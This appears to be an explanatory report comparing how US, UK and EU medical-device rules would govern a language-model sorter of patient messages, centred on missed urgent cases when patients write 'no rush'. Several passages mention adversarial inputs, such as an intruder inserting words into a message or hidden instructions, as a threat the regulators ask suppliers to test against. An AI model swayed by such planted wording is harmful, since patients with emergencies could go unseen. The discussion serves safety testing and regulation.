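None of the four criteria sets a minimum accuracy. A sorter that missed half of the urgent messages could be exempt if its users had the time and information to check each label. The FDA recommends that suppliers describe their validation studies, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or highly variable. It also recommends that the output identify unknowns such as "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". A program might flag the misspelling "tihgt" as unexpected input, but it would not flag "no rush",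 which is ordinary English. The guidance uses "robustness" to describe the quality of datasets and clinical studies, not a model's behaviour when the wording changes.

The FDA does not review exempt software before sale, so any independent testing is left to the hospital that buys it. However, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring an exempt function back under regulation, after notice and a period for comment, if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

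### What a supplier of a regulated tool should submit

Many moderate-risk devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the supplier shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with no equivalent can use the De Novo route. Suppliers must meet the legal requirements of either route, but FDA guidance is advisory, and "should" in it marks a recommendation. A supplier can use another method but then has to persuade the reviewers to accept it.

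The main advice on AI has even less force. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is marked "Not for implementation" and was still a draft in July 2026. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority B-list for the fiscal year ending in September 2026.

Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists documents that the draft recommends, including a device description, performance validation, a risk management plan and labelling that explains the software's limitations. DLA Piper's *FDA issues Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions draft guidance* (2025) adds bias, data quality and human factors. The draft covers all kinds of AI devices, and its main subjects might apply to a message sorter as follows.

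| Subject | Evidence a message sorter would need |
|---|---|
| Data | Where the messages came from, who set the reference labels, and a check that no near-copies of training messages are in the test |
| Performance by subgroup | The miss rate on urgent messages for each language and patient group, as well as overall |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval for each miss rate, and the variation between repeated runs |
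| Risk management | The hazard "urgent message labelled routine", with its causes and safeguards |
| Monitoring | A plan for clinicians to review messages that the sorter labelled "routine" after release |

The draft also lists model evasion, the hostile use of adversarial examples, as a cybersecurity threat. A patient who plays down chest pain is not attacking the model, so a supplier would have to address such ordinary wording under performance validation.

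An advisory committee told the FDA that submissions for generative AI should also cover repeatability, the rate and severity of errors, and the results of stress tests. The committee acknowledged that suppliers may struggle to provide this information if they build on another company's model.

**Planned changes.** A significant change to a cleared device can require a new submission. A predetermined change control plan lets the supplier agree certain changes with the FDA in advance. Enzai's *FDA Issues Draft Lifecycle Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* dates the final guidance on these plans for AI to 4 December 2024, and the FDA reissued it in 2025. A plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely effect on benefit and risk. For example, a supplier might propose to retrain its sorter every quarter, provided the miss rate on a fixed set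 of reworded urgent messages does not rise.

The guidance is advisory, but a supplier generally needs a new submission to depart from an authorised plan. Including a wording test in the plan would therefore make that test compulsory for that product, even though no general US guidance requires one.

**Cybersecurity.** The law itself sets part of this obligation. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires suppliers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, and a list of the software's components. The February 2026 guidance advises them on how to do this. A triage supplier would need to consider hidden instructions and an intruder who edits messages.

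When the phrase "no rush" in a message leads the classifier to assign the wrong label, the supplier has a security problem if an intruder added the phrase and a performance problem if the patient wrote it, even though the text and the label are the same. A submission that tests for only one may not cover the other.

### A cleared device with a language model

The FDA has cleared at least one device that uses a language model. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that a product called UpDoc received 510(k) clearance on 23 December 2025. It describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, used under a clinician's supervision. The trade publication MedTech Dive has since reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Both reports can be true if UpDoc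 was cleared but not yet on sale.

A triage tool could use the same design. The language model would turn the chest message into answers to fixed questions, such as whether the tightness comes on with effort, and a written protocol would set the urgency. The phrase "no rush" would then not directly affect the urgency. The model could still miss "mostly on the stairs" and give the protocol a wrong answer, so the supplier would need to test how well the model extracts facts from differently worded messages.

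### The discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy, and the FDA does not address whether existing law would allow the approaches in it. As quoted in Digital Health Insights, the FDA is considering a new approach because tests designed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI.

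The FDA's paper would place each function on a grid with two axes, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes as how independently the device acts and how severe the harm would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving information, to directing a person to act, to acting without supervision. In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them, advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high. Advice that directs a person to act remains just as directive if the device adds "talk to your doctor."

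Tools for patients may rank as higher risk than tools for professionals because patients are less able to judge an answer. The FDA also recognises that sending too many people to hospital can cause harm, as can sending too few. A public chatbot that answers the chest message is therefore near the high-risk end, even though it only gives advice.

The grid leaves suppliers with practical questions. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not say which functions count as devices, how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

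On testing, the paper is much closer to the experiments on wording. The FDA's model is the way doctors qualify, with exams followed by supervised practice. A device would first take benchmark tests covering up to ten areas, depending on its use and risk. Four of them matter most here, in Innolitics' summary:

- **Recognising emergencies:** how soon the device escalates as a conversation develops, whether it resists giving too much reassurance, and how often it errs in each direction.
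- **Staying within its role:** adversarial prompts, hidden instructions and emotional manipulation, with a penalty for refusing too often as well.
- **Reliability:** repeated runs, paraphrases, a different order of information and long conversations.
- **Subgroups:** demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy.

The supplier would test the finished product with its prompts and other settings, not just the underlying model, and would set its methods and acceptance criteria in advance. These requirements are sensible given how much the format affected the vignette tests, though clinicians would still have to check the paraphrases.

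The FDA would accept a language model as a grader if it met the same standards of independence as a human expert. Innolitics takes this to mean independence from both the supplier and the model's developer. That may not be enough, because Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies make some of the same mistakes. Innolitics would also check the grader against a sample that people have graded, which would help if the sample contained enough urgent cases.

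After the benchmarks, the next step is to confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The options range from running the device on real messages from past patients to a prospective clinical study, which the FDA may not require for every device. Shadow deployment falls between these. The device runs in a live service, but nobody sees its output. This would let a supplier test a triage device on real wording, including messages that leave out facts, without delaying anyone's care.

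### Less proof before sale, more checking afterwards

The paper's most contentious question may be whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version of the software on one group of patients, while monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted. It also has a commercial interest, since its clients would spend less on evidence before making any sales.

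The argument is stronger for errors that somebody notices. If all 70 messages missed in the earlier worked example are in the routine queue, they make up about 0.07% of it. A clinician who read 1,000 randomly chosen messages from that queue would have roughly a 50% chance of finding none of them. The clinician would need to read about 4,200 messages for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and many more to tell whether the miss rate had risen. Reviewers could concentrate on messages that mention the chest or breathing, but they would then miss patients who describe the problem in unexpected words.

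One check the FDA suggests is to rerun the original benchmarks periodically, which avoids this problem because the right answers are already known. This would also help when another company updates the model inside a device. Such updates can change how a triage tool responds to wording even if its supplier has changed nothing, and the FDA asks how suppliers should detect them. The paper also describes a voluntary scheme in which model developers could give the FDA confidential information for suppliers to cite, though suppliers would still have to evaluate the finished device.

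### The comments

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reports that there were more than 500 comments and that their advice varied widely.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care providers want the companies that make AI tools to be responsible for the tools' safety and performance. They argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

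Business groups worry more about the consequences of getting the rules wrong. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them. It warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It also asks the FDA not to treat software as a device if it falls outside the legal definition, which again raises the question of whether the message sorter is exempt.

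The providers are partly right, because a developer can run thousands of reworded messages through its model, which few clinics could do. But the developer does not know how soon or how carefully a particular clinic reads its routine queue. The FDA has asked how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians and institutions, but has not yet proposed an answer.

Suppliers may wait some time for FDA guidance. Covington points out that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the key guidance came years later.

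## What the United Kingdom asks for

A supplier that sells a message sorter to an English GP practice has to deal with both medical device law and NHS standards. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's counterpart to the FDA, enforces the device law. Two NHS standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require the supplier and the practice each to write a clinical safety case. These standards also cover health software that is not a medical device, so a supplier is less likely in England than in the United States to sell a triage tool without first writing down how it could harm someone.

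### When triage software is a medical device

The MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* explains that, under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. An online form that passes on the patient's words unchanged has no such purpose, but a sorter that labels the chest message "urgent" because of a possible heart problem very probably does, since its label is a conclusion about that patient's illness.

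Software that only summarises may not be regulated as a medical device. The MHRA has published guidance on ambient voice technology that drafts clinical notes. The trade news site HTN reports in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* that the MHRA does not regulate such products as devices if they only transcribe or summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. By the same reasoning, a program that shortened patients' messages for a GP might not be a device, even if its summaries left out details that affect how urgent a case is.

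The Regulations sort general medical devices into four risk classes, I, IIa, IIb and III. For most Class I products, the manufacturer declares that the device meets the requirements and registers it with the MHRA. From Class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called an approved body must assess the device first. Under Britain's classification rules, which come from a 1993 European directive, software meant to allow a direct diagnosis generally belongs in Class IIa or higher, and most other software ends up in Class I. A supplier therefore has a reason to describe its sorter as a way of organising requests and not to mention detecting heart attacks, even though the model and its errors are the same either way.

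The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body that the MHRA set up in September 2025, found that manufacturers self-declare many AI products as Class I, which leaves the risks and benefits to patients poorly understood. It also found that some of these products may need more than self-registration before anyone uses them (HTN gives the fullest account). ABHI, the trade association for British health technology companies, had already told the MHRA that enforcement for self-declared products was "especially low-visibility", presumably because companies that have paid for an independent assessment dislike competing with rivals that have not.

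For a triage tool, self-declaration means nobody outside the company has to check its miss rate before sale. Since June 2025, rules for Great Britain have required manufacturers to collect information on devices in use and to report serious incidents after sale. But those duties depend on somebody noticing that the software contributed to an incident, which is unlikely when the only trace is a message in the routine queue.

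### What the two safety standards require

DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy and use them. NHS bodies introduced the standards in 2009 and published the current versions in 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. A supplier whose triage tool is a medical device has to follow both DCB0129 and ISO 14971, an international risk standard for devices.

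The two standards ask for much the same set of documents, but about different things. The table applies them to a message sorter.

| | Supplier, under DCB0129 | GP practice or hospital, under DCB0160 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical safety officer | A registered clinician who reviews the product's risks and signs off its release | A registered clinician who reviews the risks of local use and signs off going live |
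| Clinical risk management plan | Who does the safety work, when, and how much risk is acceptable | The same for this deployment |
| Hazard log | Hazards that come from the product, such as a model that gives too much weight to "no rush" | Hazards that come from local use, such as a routine queue that nobody opens at weekends |
| Clinical safety case report | The argument that the product is acceptably safe for its intended use | The argument that it is acceptably safe in this practice, with its staff and opening hours |

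According to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, the supplier has to start this work at the earliest stage of development and continue it through maintenance until the product is withdrawn. Before deployment, the supplier presents its findings to the buyer, which checks them. NHS England provides templates for the documents. Buyers also look at the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a national baseline for digital products entering the NHS that includes clinical risk management.

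The division of work is sensible, but it makes the practice depend on the supplier. If the supplier's report gives only overall accuracy, the practice's safety officer has no figure for missed urgent messages and can only guess how many the evening check needs to catch.

### The risk grid

The supplier and the practice score each hazard's severity and likelihood to decide whether it is acceptable. The guidance to the standards includes an example grid that combines the two into a risk score from 1 to 5, and many organisations use it unchanged.

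| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A risk score of 5 is unacceptable. At 4, the organisation must remove the hazard or add safeguards. A score of 3 is tolerable only if reducing the risk further is impractical. A score of 2 is acceptable if the cost of reducing the risk further would outweigh the benefit, and a score of 1 needs no action. The death of one patient counts as major, and the deaths of several count as catastrophic.

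The likelihood levels are descriptions in words, with "very high" meaning certain or almost certain and "very low" meaning a negligible possibility. They do not specify whether to count per message, per practice or per year, and for triage this choice can decide the result. The earlier worked example had 1.4 serious harms a year among 100,000 messages. Suppose that each of those harms is a death:

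- **Per message**, the chance is about 1 in 71,000. That is "very low", and the score is 2.
- **Per year at one average practice**, with about 12,000 clinical messages, the chance of at least one death is about 15%. That is probably "low", and the score is 3.
- **Per year across all 100,000 messages**, the chance is about 75%. That is "high", and the score is 4.

The supplier could honestly report either a 2 or a 4 for the same product. If it also reasoned that one fault in a shared model could kill several patients over time, it would rate the severity as catastrophic and the score would be 5. A buyer comparing two suppliers' hazard logs therefore has to know what each supplier counted.

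Safety officers score each hazard before and after its safeguards, and the second score usually determines whether the product goes live. A supplier might rate a missed urgent message as "high", then change the rating to "low" after writing "clinician reviews all requests" in the safeguards column. Clinicians often accept a wrong recommendation, so the lower score is justified only if there is evidence that the review happens in time and catches the error.

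### What the standards omit about machine learning

DCB0129 and DCB0160 set out a process for finding and controlling hazards. They set no maximum miss rate and require no test on reworded text. A supplier could list "model misreads unusual wording" as a hazard, score it and cite a good result on a standard test as the safeguard. A careful safety officer would ask for more, but the standards do not specify what.

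The current versions date from 2018, the year Google released BERT and four years before ChatGPT. They best suit software that behaves the same way every time, where an engineer can trace a hazard to a particular rule or screen and correct it. A language model may have no such rule. A supplier that changes the prompt to make the model ignore "no rush" could worsen its performance on another phrase, and would have to retest the whole set of messages to find out.

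Updates are another difficulty. NHS England acknowledges that developers now release small changes continuously instead of building a system in one long sequence. A safety case report describes the product at one moment, so a supplier needs to decide which changes are large enough to require a new report.

NHS England accepts that AI and machine learning bring new kinds of risk that the current standards do not adequately address.

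### Legal force, and the 2026 consultation

NHS England's guide for developers says that compliance with the standards is "legally required" and that a product that fails DCB0129 cannot go on the market. Its review of the standards is more precise, saying that bodies with a health or care function must "have regard to" them. They must take the standards seriously and need a good reason to depart from them, but this is weaker than a duty to comply. The duty falls on the NHS bodies and not directly on their suppliers.

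In practice, buyers enforce DCB0129, since they are supposed to check a supplier's compliance before deploying its product. How well this works depends on the buyer. All the focus groups in NHS England's review wanted the standards to remain mandatory, and they consistently described current ways of securing compliance as insufficient.

Parliament has since created stronger powers. Section 95 of the Health and Care Act 2022, in force since 7 July 2025, replaced the duty to "have regard to" standards with "must comply". Section 121 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in force since 5 February 2026, lets the duty extend to IT providers. Neither change applies to the 2018 versions of the standards. NHS England expects future revisions to use the new powers, which would make suppliers legally answerable under these standards for their own safety cases for the first time.

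NHS England ran 11 focus groups on the two standards between January and July 2025, with manufacturers, care providers, safety officers and industry experts. Every group identified critical gaps, including AI governance, digital inclusion and interactions between complex systems. Participants also wanted stronger monitoring after a system goes live, and they widely supported tiered requirements that rise with risk. They did not think any existing standard could replace the two.

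A public consultation followed from 29 June to 11 September 2026. NHS England's questionnaire has 41 questions, and the only one specifically about AI, in the optional third section, is whether the implementation guidance should extend to AI-enabled technology. NHS England told respondents that changes to the specifications themselves would probably come from answers to the second section, so AI could end up covered only in guidance that suppliers may ignore, and not in the binding specifications. Respondents could still propose AI requirements for the specifications, because the second section included an open question where they could suggest wording for missing requirements.

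None of the questions is about how a supplier should test a model, but several are indirectly relevant. One is whether safety officers should assess cyber-attacks that alter patient information, which would include an intruder adding "no rush" to a message. Another is about many organisations using similar technology, where one fault can affect them all. A question on accessibility uses the example of pulse oximeters, which must work on all skin tones. A triage model that misses urgent messages more often when people write in a second language is a very similar case, and a mandatory accessibility requirement could oblige the supplier to measure this.

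A short addition to DCB0129 would do more for triage than general guidance on AI. It could require suppliers to report the miss rate on urgent cases with a confidence interval, measure it again on reworded cases that clinicians have checked, and repeat both tests after every model update. NHS England plans to publish a report on the consultation responses and its proposed approach to the revision. It expects to deliver some new guidance and templates quickly, while other changes will take longer.

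### The National Commission's reasons

The National Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, the day before the consultation on the NHS standards closed. Alastair Denniston, an eye specialist, chaired the commission, and Henrietta Hughes, a GP and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, was deputy chair. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

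It mainly argues that regulators designed the present system for products that stay the same and can be judged reliably at one point in time. AI products change quickly and perform differently in different places, depending on the data, staff and routines around them. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who chaired the Commission's technology group, added that generative AI can behave differently in different circumstances, so regulators cannot rely on a single approval. The vignette tests support this. The share of missed emergencies depended heavily on the test format, so a regulator granting a single approval would have recorded whichever figure the supplier had chosen to measure.

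Many respondents to the Commission's call for evidence had reached similar conclusions. The MHRA (2026) received 761 responses. Most healthcare professionals, care providers and companies wanted "significant reform" without a complete overhaul, while patients and the public split almost evenly between significant reform (34%) and a complete overhaul (35%). Respondents broadly agreed that one-off approval was not enough for AI. One public body wanted manufacturers to keep analysing errors in use, including near misses and false negatives such as a missed urgent message. Respondents chose to take part, and the MHRA presents the results as a summary of their views, not as findings about how well the present system performs.

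In separate workshops run by the Health Foundation, a charity, 78 members of the public chose accuracy as their top priority. However, a high overall accuracy can hide missed urgent messages. Another principle from the workshops was that AI should not give any group worse care, which would require figures for each group of patients.

### Staged authorisation

The Commission recommends that the MHRA authorise new AI models in stages. A model would first work under close supervision and tight limits, and its supplier would have to show that it was safe in real use before the model received fuller authorisation. HTN reports that the first stage could take place, with extra safeguards, at providers that have shown they are ready for AI.

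This could suit triage well, because a practice eventually reads its patients' messages anyway. During the first stage, a clinician could record each message's urgency before seeing the model's label. The practice would then have an independent reference label for every message, with the messages in patients' own words, and the software would not make anyone wait longer.

However, the stage would have to include enough practices. Showing a miss rate below 1% would take about 300 urgent cases with none missed. An average English practice receives about six urgent online requests a month, so it would need 50 months to supply that many, while ten practices would need five months. If a fifth of urgent messages use difficult wording, showing a miss rate below 1% for those messages alone would take 50 practices over the same five months. A pilot at two or three practices would reveal a very bad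 model but could not show that a fairly good one was safe.

*Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (Flashman, 2026) describes the recommendations as rebalancing evidence towards the period after a product goes on the market. This resembles the exchange the FDA is considering. It has the same weakness in triage, because clinicians would have to keep reading messages that the model labelled "routine", and a practice could easily drop that work once the supervised stage ends.

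### Monitoring, responsibility and penalties

The Commission wants devices to be monitored continuously in real use after authorisation, for as long as they are in service. Manufacturers would report on performance more regularly, and there would be a process for reporting when performance gets worse. The Commission also wants improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and clinicians report problems with medicines and devices to the MHRA. It wants a public search tool for safety information on particular AI devices, including adverse incidents.

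ABHI had explained why incident reports are a poor fit for software. Traditional enforcement depends on finding a device that has visibly failed, but software does harm indirectly, through misleading outputs or users who trust it too much. Finding that kind of harm takes performance monitoring, because there may be no obvious failure to report. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in NHS hospitals, said that performance can change once a system is in routine use. He has a commercial interest in more monitoring, but a change in the model or the patients could easily affect performance.

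The Commission proposes distinct duties for manufacturers, providers, professionals and regulators. Contracts would state which safeguards each side must maintain, so that frontline staff do not bear all the responsibility after a product goes live. A contract for a sorter might require the practice to open the routine queue before closing time and the supplier to give notice of every model update. The government would also develop a toolbox to help providers judge whether they are ready for a product.

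Respondents to the call for evidence had agreed less about who should be liable when something goes wrong. Some would hold the professional liable, others the provider or the manufacturer, and many wanted to divide liability according to the circumstances. If a GP overlooks an urgent message that the software labelled "routine", the GP, the provider and the manufacturer each have a plausible case against the other two. The Commission asks the government to ensure that patients can get redress, which leaves open how liability should be divided.

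It also recommends stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, including fines for manufacturers that break the law. Fines could deter a supplier from hiding incidents or selling an unregistered device, but they would do little about a sorter that misses casually worded messages if no rule limits how many it may miss.

### What the Commission says about testing

The clearest recommendation on testing is that the MHRA should give manufacturers guidance on including human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, when they develop, design and test software. HSSIB welcomed this proposal. For triage, a human factors test could measure whether receptionists read unflagged messages less carefully after a month of using the sorter. The result would quantify a safeguard that is often taken for granted in hazard logs.

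Robustness gets less attention. Neither the MHRA's announcement nor HTN's longer account mentions tests on reworded inputs. In the call for evidence, one public body listed making systems "robust in real clinical contexts" among a manufacturer's duties, but did not describe how to check this. The Commission does treat health equity as part of safety and performance. In its foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), it asks readers to consider how every recommendation affects everyone. A supplier can hardly show that a text model is equitable without comparing miss rates between people who write differently.

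Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which provided research for the Commission, said the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to implement and monitor AI at the scale now needed. This may be the largest obstacle. Practices often buy triage software because they cannot keep up with their messages, and under these plans their clinicians would have to review a sample of those messages a second time.

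### The government response and AI Airlock

On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations. The MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) sets out the resulting commitments, some firmer than others. The MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices, and a consultation in 2027 on which products count as devices and in which class. The government has committed only to exploring possible routes for staged authorisation. A roadmap with timings and responsibilities for every recommendation is due by spring 2027. Until the rules change, a supplier can still self-declare a Class I sorter.

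The consultation on device classes may matter most for triage. If the MHRA moved triage tools into Class IIa, an approved body would have to examine the supplier's evidence before sale, and could ask for results on reworded messages even if no rule specifically required them. The draft guidance on changes could also let a supplier agree in advance to rerun a fixed set of urgent messages when it updates its software, as the FDA's change control plans already allow.

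The MHRA is trying out some of these ideas in AI Airlock, its regulatory sandbox, where developers and regulators work on real products in a controlled setting to find out what evidence the rules should require. After a pilot and a second phase, the government has funded AI Airlock for another three years. The third phase, which deals specifically with monitoring products after they go on sale, opened for applications on the day of the government's response. The first companies are due to be selected in November 2026.

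For a language model that sorts messages, a sandbox could most usefully establish how to find missed urgent cases without having a clinician read everything. Developers could compare a random sample of the routine queue with a sample chosen by a second model, counting the misses found in each for the same hours of reading. Patient Safety Learning, a charity, has suggested linking sandbox results to the clinical safety cases that manufacturers and providers have to complete. A practice's safety officer could then base the likelihood score for a missed message on a measured rate instead of the group judgement often used today.

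## What the European Union and international standards ask for

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, puts most software that influences diagnosis or treatment in a class that needs a certificate from a notified body, the EU's equivalent of an approved body. This makes it much harder to sell a message sorter without outside assessment than in England, where a supplier may be able to do so by declaring it a Class I device. The EU's AI Act of 2024 will add robustness duties, including some on adversarial examples, but the EU has postponed them to 2027 and 2028.

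### Rule 11 and the risk class

Under Rule 11 of the MDR, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa or higher. It is in Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Most other software is in Class I.

A literal reading of the rule would put the sorter in Class III, because a "routine" label on the chest message could contribute to a death. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, is less strict. It also considers how much the software's output determines the patient's care.

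| Role of the software's output | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | III | IIb | IIa |
| Drives clinical management | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Informs clinical management | IIa | IIa | IIa |

In the international scheme behind this table, triage counts as driving clinical management, so the sorter would probably be Class IIb if the supplier intends it to catch heart attacks. To put the sorter in Class I or outside the MDR, the supplier would have to argue that nobody uses its labels for medical decisions, which is plausible only for a task like separating prescription requests from sick notes.

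Some older triage software has still had no outside assessment. A supplier that declared its product Class I under the previous directive before 26 May 2021 may keep selling it until the end of 2028, provided that the supplier applied to a notified body in time and has not significantly changed the product.

### Clinical evaluation and follow-up

The MDR requires a clinical evaluation, a planned and continuing review of the evidence that a device is safe and performs as intended. The Coordination Group's guidance divides the evidence for software into three parts. The supplier would show that the symptoms the sorter relies on indicate urgency, that the sorter labels messages correctly, and that the labels are useful for its intended patients and practices. Tests on reworded messages belong mainly in the second part, and tests on patients' real messages in the third.

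The MDR also requires manufacturers to design software for "repeatability, reliability and performance". A manufacturer whose language model gives the chest message different labels on different runs would have to explain why that is acceptable. But the MDR sets no maximum miss rate. The manufacturer specifies and justifies how much clinical evidence is needed, and the notified body decides whether the justification is good enough.

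After sale, the supplier must keep collecting clinical data and updating the evaluation. It must write a safety report at least every year for Class IIb and III devices and every two years for Class IIa. It must report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if a patient has died. For triage, the duty to collect data is more promising than the duty to report incidents, because incident reports will miss most wrong labels. A notified body could ask the supplier to have clinicians read a random sample of each practice's routine queue.

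### Two routes to high-risk status

The AI Act applies its main safety duties only to "high-risk" systems. A triage tool can count as high-risk because it is a regulated product or because its use is listed in Annex III.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the product route's two conditions. The AI system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, and that law must require a third-party assessment. The MDR is on the list, so a sorter in Class IIa or above meets both conditions.

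Annex III lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The Commission's draft chapter on these uses, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), gives the example of software that prioritises patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment. Another example is a chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service. Software that schedules medical appointments falls outside the list, partly because it does not deal with life-threatening emergencies.

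A GP's message sorter falls between these examples, since some of its messages are emergencies but most are not. Where it falls matters only if the sorter is not already a regulated product. Ranking patients by urgency from their symptoms seems to require some kind of clinical assessment, so most text triage tools will probably take the product route. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) points out that emergency triage tools that count as devices must comply with both the MDR and the AI Act.

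The Act exempts listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, such as showing rescuers the locations and temperatures of casualties. A triage tool could rarely use this exemption, because systems that profile people do not qualify, and profiling includes automated evaluation of a person's health.

### Articles 15 and 9

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. It treats accidental and hostile inputs separately.

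To be robust, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those arising from its interaction with people. Spelling mistakes clearly count. A message in which a patient describes chest tightness and then writes "no rush" is arguably inconsistent too, though a supplier could reply that it contains no error and is just what the patient wrote.

The Act's cybersecurity rules require the system to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its output. Where appropriate, the supplier's measures must address "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion. These rules cover an intruder who adds "no rush" to someone else's message. A patient who exaggerates to be seen sooner is an authorised user, so the Act's rules on foreseeable misuse fit that case better.

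Article 15 requires the supplier to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but it does not require TextFooler or any other particular test. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the level of robustness the supplier has tested and any known circumstances that could affect it. If a supplier knows that its sorter misses urgent messages more often when patients play down their symptoms, the supplier will have to tell the hospital.

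Article 9 also requires the supplier to manage risk continuously. The supplier has to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. A supplier could hardly call the risk from changes in wording unforeseeable, because experiments on it have been published. The supplier also has to consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

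Article 9's rule on testing is the closest the Act comes to a numerical requirement. Before release, the supplier must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. The patient-facing symptom product that failed its own 5% limit on missed urgent cases was tested this way. But the supplier chooses the threshold, so another supplier could set its limit at 20% and pass, unless an assessor objected.

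### Which duties apply now

Articles 9 and 15 do not yet apply to any triage tool. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| MDR classification, clinical evaluation and follow-up | Applies now |
| AI Act: measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Applies now |
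| AI Act: telling people that they are talking to an AI system | Applies now |
| AI Act Articles 9 and 15, uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (was 2 August 2026) |
| AI Act Articles 9 and 15, regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (was 2 August 2027) |
| The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

A system already on the market before the new duties apply to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly or it is intended for public authorities. According to the European Parliament and Council, one unit lawfully sold before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. This could discourage improvements, because a supplier that retrains its sorter to handle casual wording might have to meet all the new duties, while one that leaves the fault alone would not. What counts as a significant change is therefore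 important, especially if another company updates the language model inside the product.

Medical devices may not have to meet every AI Act requirement even in 2028. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, and it can limit Articles 9 to 15 of the Act there. The two sets of rules overlap heavily on risk management. The case for limiting the robustness requirements is weaker, because the MDR's general reliability requirements do not mention inputs designed to make a model fail.

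### The proposal to revise device law

A second reform, which the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025, could change more. It would revise the MDR and its sister regulation on laboratory tests. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists looser classification for certain devices and an end to fixed five-year recertification among the main changes. The Commission also proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Articles 9 and 15 do not apply directly to products in Section B, so equivalent rules have to come from the law governing the product.

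Parliament had wanted something similar in the July regulation. MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* reports that the Council's preference for parallel duties under both laws prevailed. Machinery moved to Section B, but medical devices stayed in Section A.

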